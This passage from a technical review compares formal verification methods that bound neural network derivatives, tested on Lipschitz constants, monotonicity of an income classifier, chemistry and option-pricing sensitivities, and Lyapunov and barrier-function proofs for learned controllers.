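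The results hold across training runs. Over five random initializations of the small digit network, the bounds from the sloped lines averaged 734 (standard deviation 64), and those from RecurJac averaged 1,154 (standard deviation 98). Shi and colleagues say that networks with tens of convolutional layers, such as ResNets for full-sized photographs, are still out of reach.

### Monotonicity of an income classifier

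Monotonicity depends only on the sign of a derivative, so a moderately loose bound can be good enough. Both groups used the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from personal data whether someone has a high income. They tested whether the network's score always rises, or always falls, with each of five numerical features: age, years of education, capital gain, capital loss and hours worked per week.

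Laurel and colleagues used a small network with 87 inputs and two hidden layers of ten tanh neurons each. They let all five features vary at once around each of 100 people, which gives 500 partial derivatives per radius. The radius is in standard deviations, and at 0.4 a box around the average person covers ages 33.2 to 44.1 and working weeks of 35.5 to 45.4 hours.

Once the radius reached 0.05, intervals could no longer prove most of the cases they had proved at smaller radii. Zonotopes and Pasado proved similar numbers of cases up to about 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.6, the number proved with zonotopes fell almost to zero, while the number proved with Pasado remained high. Beyond 0.6, where the age range is more than 16 years wide, all three methods failed on most features. Intervals took 0.079 seconds on average, zonotopes 12 seconds and Pasado 39 seconds.

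A proof can fail because the bound is too loose or because the derivative really does change sign. A search for two inputs where the derivative has opposite signs would distinguish these causes, but the paper does not report one. Some boxes also contain inputs that could not describe a real person. At radius 0.4, the box around the average person includes capital gains as low as −1,900, although losses are recorded as a separate feature. The network may behave irregularly on such inputs without any effect on real cases.

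Shi and colleagues set a different task. Their ReLU network had 512 neurons in each hidden layer, and they varied one feature at a time over its whole range in the dataset. The table shows for how many of 100 people each method proved that the score rises with the feature:

| Feature | RecurJac | Sloped lines |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32 | 40 |
| Years of education | 55 | 58 |
| Capital gain | 0 | 5 |
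| Capital loss | 4 | 7 |
| Hours per week | 95 | 98 |

Neither method proved a falling score for anyone. The sloped lines proved 208 of 500 cases and RecurJac proved 186, a much smaller difference than in the Lipschitz tests. Shi and colleagues conclude from the low counts for capital gain and loss that their network learned little monotonicity in these features, but the counts do not establish this because loose bounds would also produce them.

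### Sensitivities in chemistry and finance

Derivatives also measure how strongly a simulation's result depends on its parameters. Laurel and colleagues studied a reversible reaction in which the concentration C of a substance changes at the rate

−k₁·C + k₋₁·(C₀ − C),

where k₁ and k₋₁ are the speeds of the forward and backward reactions. They trained a network to compute this rate and simulated the reaction with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta solver, which calls the network four times per time step. Sixteen steps therefore chain 64 network evaluations, and the derivative program has to pass through all of them.

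The experiment compared interval, zonotope and Pasado bounds on the derivative with respect to k₁ for 512 combinations of ranges, step sizes and step counts. The interval bounds were wider than 10²⁰ in 492 cases. Pasado's bounds were 1.65 times narrower than the zonotope bounds on average (geometric mean), and lay strictly inside them in 497 cases. In the other 15, neither bound contained the other.

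In one setting, this modest gain was enough to complete a proof. With k₁ between 2.95 and 3.05, Pasado proved for all 16 steps that a faster forward reaction lowers the concentration, while zonotopes proved it only for the first twelve. Pasado was also faster in this test.

The original equation has an exact solution, so we can estimate the true range by hand. After 16 steps of 0.025, the derivative lies between about −0.111 and −0.079. The zonotope's upper limit is 0 or higher, which is too high by at least 0.079, more than twice the width of the true range. This comparison assumes the network's derivatives are close to the equation's. Laurel and colleagues report only that the two simulations give nearly identical results.

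Laurel and colleagues' finance test used the Black–Scholes model, a formula for the price of an option. Traders use its derivatives, called the greeks, to measure how the price responds to the market. The test covered five greeks and 54 combinations of input ranges, for 270 bounds in all, computed using reverse mode. On average, Pasado's bounds were 2.81 times narrower than the zonotope bounds and 4.03 times narrower than the interval bounds. They lay strictly inside the zonotope bounds in 263 of the 270 cases. Pasado took an average of 0.05 seconds per combination, compared with 0.01 for zonotopes and 0.0015 for intervals.

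The gain was larger for wider input ranges, as in the haze test. The volatility is centred on 5, or 500% a year, far above that of ordinary shares. The greeks have known formulas, so the paper could have computed exact ranges, but it compares only the three methods.

### The Lyapunov condition

The most demanding tests concern controllers. A controller reads a system's state x and chooses an action u(x), after which the state moves with velocity g(x, u(x)). The full version of the stability condition from the first section requires a resting point x*, a set S that no trajectory leaves and a Lyapunov function V with

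```
V(x*) = 0
V(x) > 0                     for every other x in S
∇V(x) · g(x, u(x)) < 0       for every other x in S
```

Every trajectory that starts in S then approaches x*. If V is a neural network, its gradient appears in the last line, where each partial derivative multiplies one component of the velocity. The controller may be a second network, but the condition uses only its output, not its derivative.

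The condition on V involves a gradient only in continuous time. For systems that move in discrete steps, V must be smaller at the next state than at the current one. Li and colleagues use this condition as the first example of a proof in their 2026 tutorial.

A small example shows why the products are hard to bound. Let x₁ be a position and x₂ a speed, and let the controller set the acceleration to u = −x₁ − x₂. With V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², the rate of change is

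(2x₁ + x₂)·x₂ − (x₁ + 2x₂)·(x₁ + x₂).

This simplifies to −V, so it is negative everywhere except at the resting point. A verifier that works with the products as written does not make this simplification. For x₁ and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, interval bounds give an upper limit of 0.21, which is too loose to prove that the expression is negative. Averaged McCormick bounds give −1.2x₁ − 1.2x₂ + 0.57, which is at most −0.15 and therefore proves it. The exact maximum is −0.27.

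### Stability proofs for learned controllers

In 2025, Li and colleagues trained a stabilizing controller together with a Lyapunov function V and verified them with α,β-CROWN, using the linear bounds on tanh′ and σ′ described earlier. The trained V need not be exactly 0 at the resting point, so the strict Lyapunov condition usually fails near that point. They therefore proved the condition only where V lies between two thresholds, c₁ and c₂. A second condition ensures that trajectories with V ≤ c₂ cannot leave the training region.

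Together these conditions prove that every trajectory starting with V ≤ c₂ reaches the inner set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there, but not that it reaches the resting point. In example runs on the two- and four-dimensional systems, the inner set took up less than 0.1% of the whole.

When the verifier finds a counterexample during the search, it raises the threshold c₁ or lowers the threshold c₂ just enough to exclude it. The band only shrinks, so all earlier proofs remain valid and the search never has to restart.

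Li and colleagues compared the running times with those of dReal, the solver that earlier work on continuous-time systems commonly used:

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.94 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.00 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.64 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.94 s |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 2 | 114 s | 3.77 s |
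| Path tracking, weak steering | 2 | 142 s | 3.67 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | no result | 76,443 s |
| Planar quadrotor, one set only | 6 | no result | 209,504 s |

The paper summarizes the speed-up as 40 to 10,000 times, but the smallest ratio in the table is about 30. Proof times also rise steeply with dimension. All two-dimensional proofs took about four seconds, while the cart-pole proof took 21 hours.

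For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues proved only a weaker result in 58 hours, that the condition holds in a band from V = 0.2 to V = 0.20001. This means that a drone starting with V ≤ 0.2 never leaves that set, a property called forward invariance, but not that it settles down. For this system's full region and for two other six-dimensional aircraft models, they rely on a gradient-based search that found no counterexample. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, more than a million sampled trajectories all converged, but longer searches often still found violations of the Lyapunov condition. They attribute the difficulty in higher dimensions to loose bounds on the product of gradient and velocity.

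They also report stable regions between 5 and 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. These figures are weak evidence for the value of tighter derivative bounds, because the gain comes from the training method, the earlier methods work in discrete time, and the largest figure is for the planar quadrotor, whose full region is unproven.

The proofs still depended on training. On the cart-pole, every run of the full procedure produced a provable controller. Without the second training stage, which searches for counterexamples and trains on them, every controller passed the trajectory test but none passed formal verification.

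### The barrier condition

A control barrier function B serves a different purpose: it proves that a system can stay within a safe set. Vertovec and colleagues (also in 2025) consider systems whose velocity is f(x) + g(x)u, where the action u has fixed limits. B must be negative at every unsafe state. Wherever B(x) ≥ 0, it must also satisfy

∇B(x)·f(x) + max over u of ∇B(x)·g(x)·u + α·B(x) ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant, set to 1 in their experiments. At the edge, where B = 0, some allowed action must keep B from falling. Further inside, B may fall, but no faster than α·B. The system can then always remain where B ≥ 0.

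The network's gradient enters twice, multiplied by f and by g. The maximum over u is easy, because the expression is linear in each action and the best choice is at one end of its range. For the position and speed example, with an acceleration between −1 and 1, the condition becomes

∂B/∂x₁·x₂ + |∂B/∂x₂| + α·B ≥ 0.

Vertovec and colleagues bounded these products with their linear bounds on the gradient and McCormick bounds. They tested six systems with two to four state variables and tanh networks, and gave dReal the same networks wherever they compared the two. Each row is a different system:

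| Neurons in the hidden layers | Linear bounds | Regions examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.66 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.83 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | out of time |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | out of time |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 s | 4,608 | no comparison |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | no comparison |

The linear bounds completed all six proofs on a desktop computer with an older graphics card. In the two cases that dReal also finished, they were about 380 and 310 times faster than dReal. The largest network took about 16 milliseconds per region, compared with about 1 millisecond for the networks with two layers of 64 neurons. The hardest case was slow because it needed more than three million regions.

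It is unclear how much of the speed-up over dReal comes from tighter bounds. Both new methods process many regions at once on a graphics processor, and Li and colleagues, in their 2026 tutorial, attribute the poor scaling of general-purpose solvers to their limited use of such hardware. Neither 2025 paper reports running times for its own verifier with looser derivative bounds, which would isolate the effect. The comparison between sloped lines and constant intervals in the same software is better evidence that tighter derivative bounds matter by themselves.
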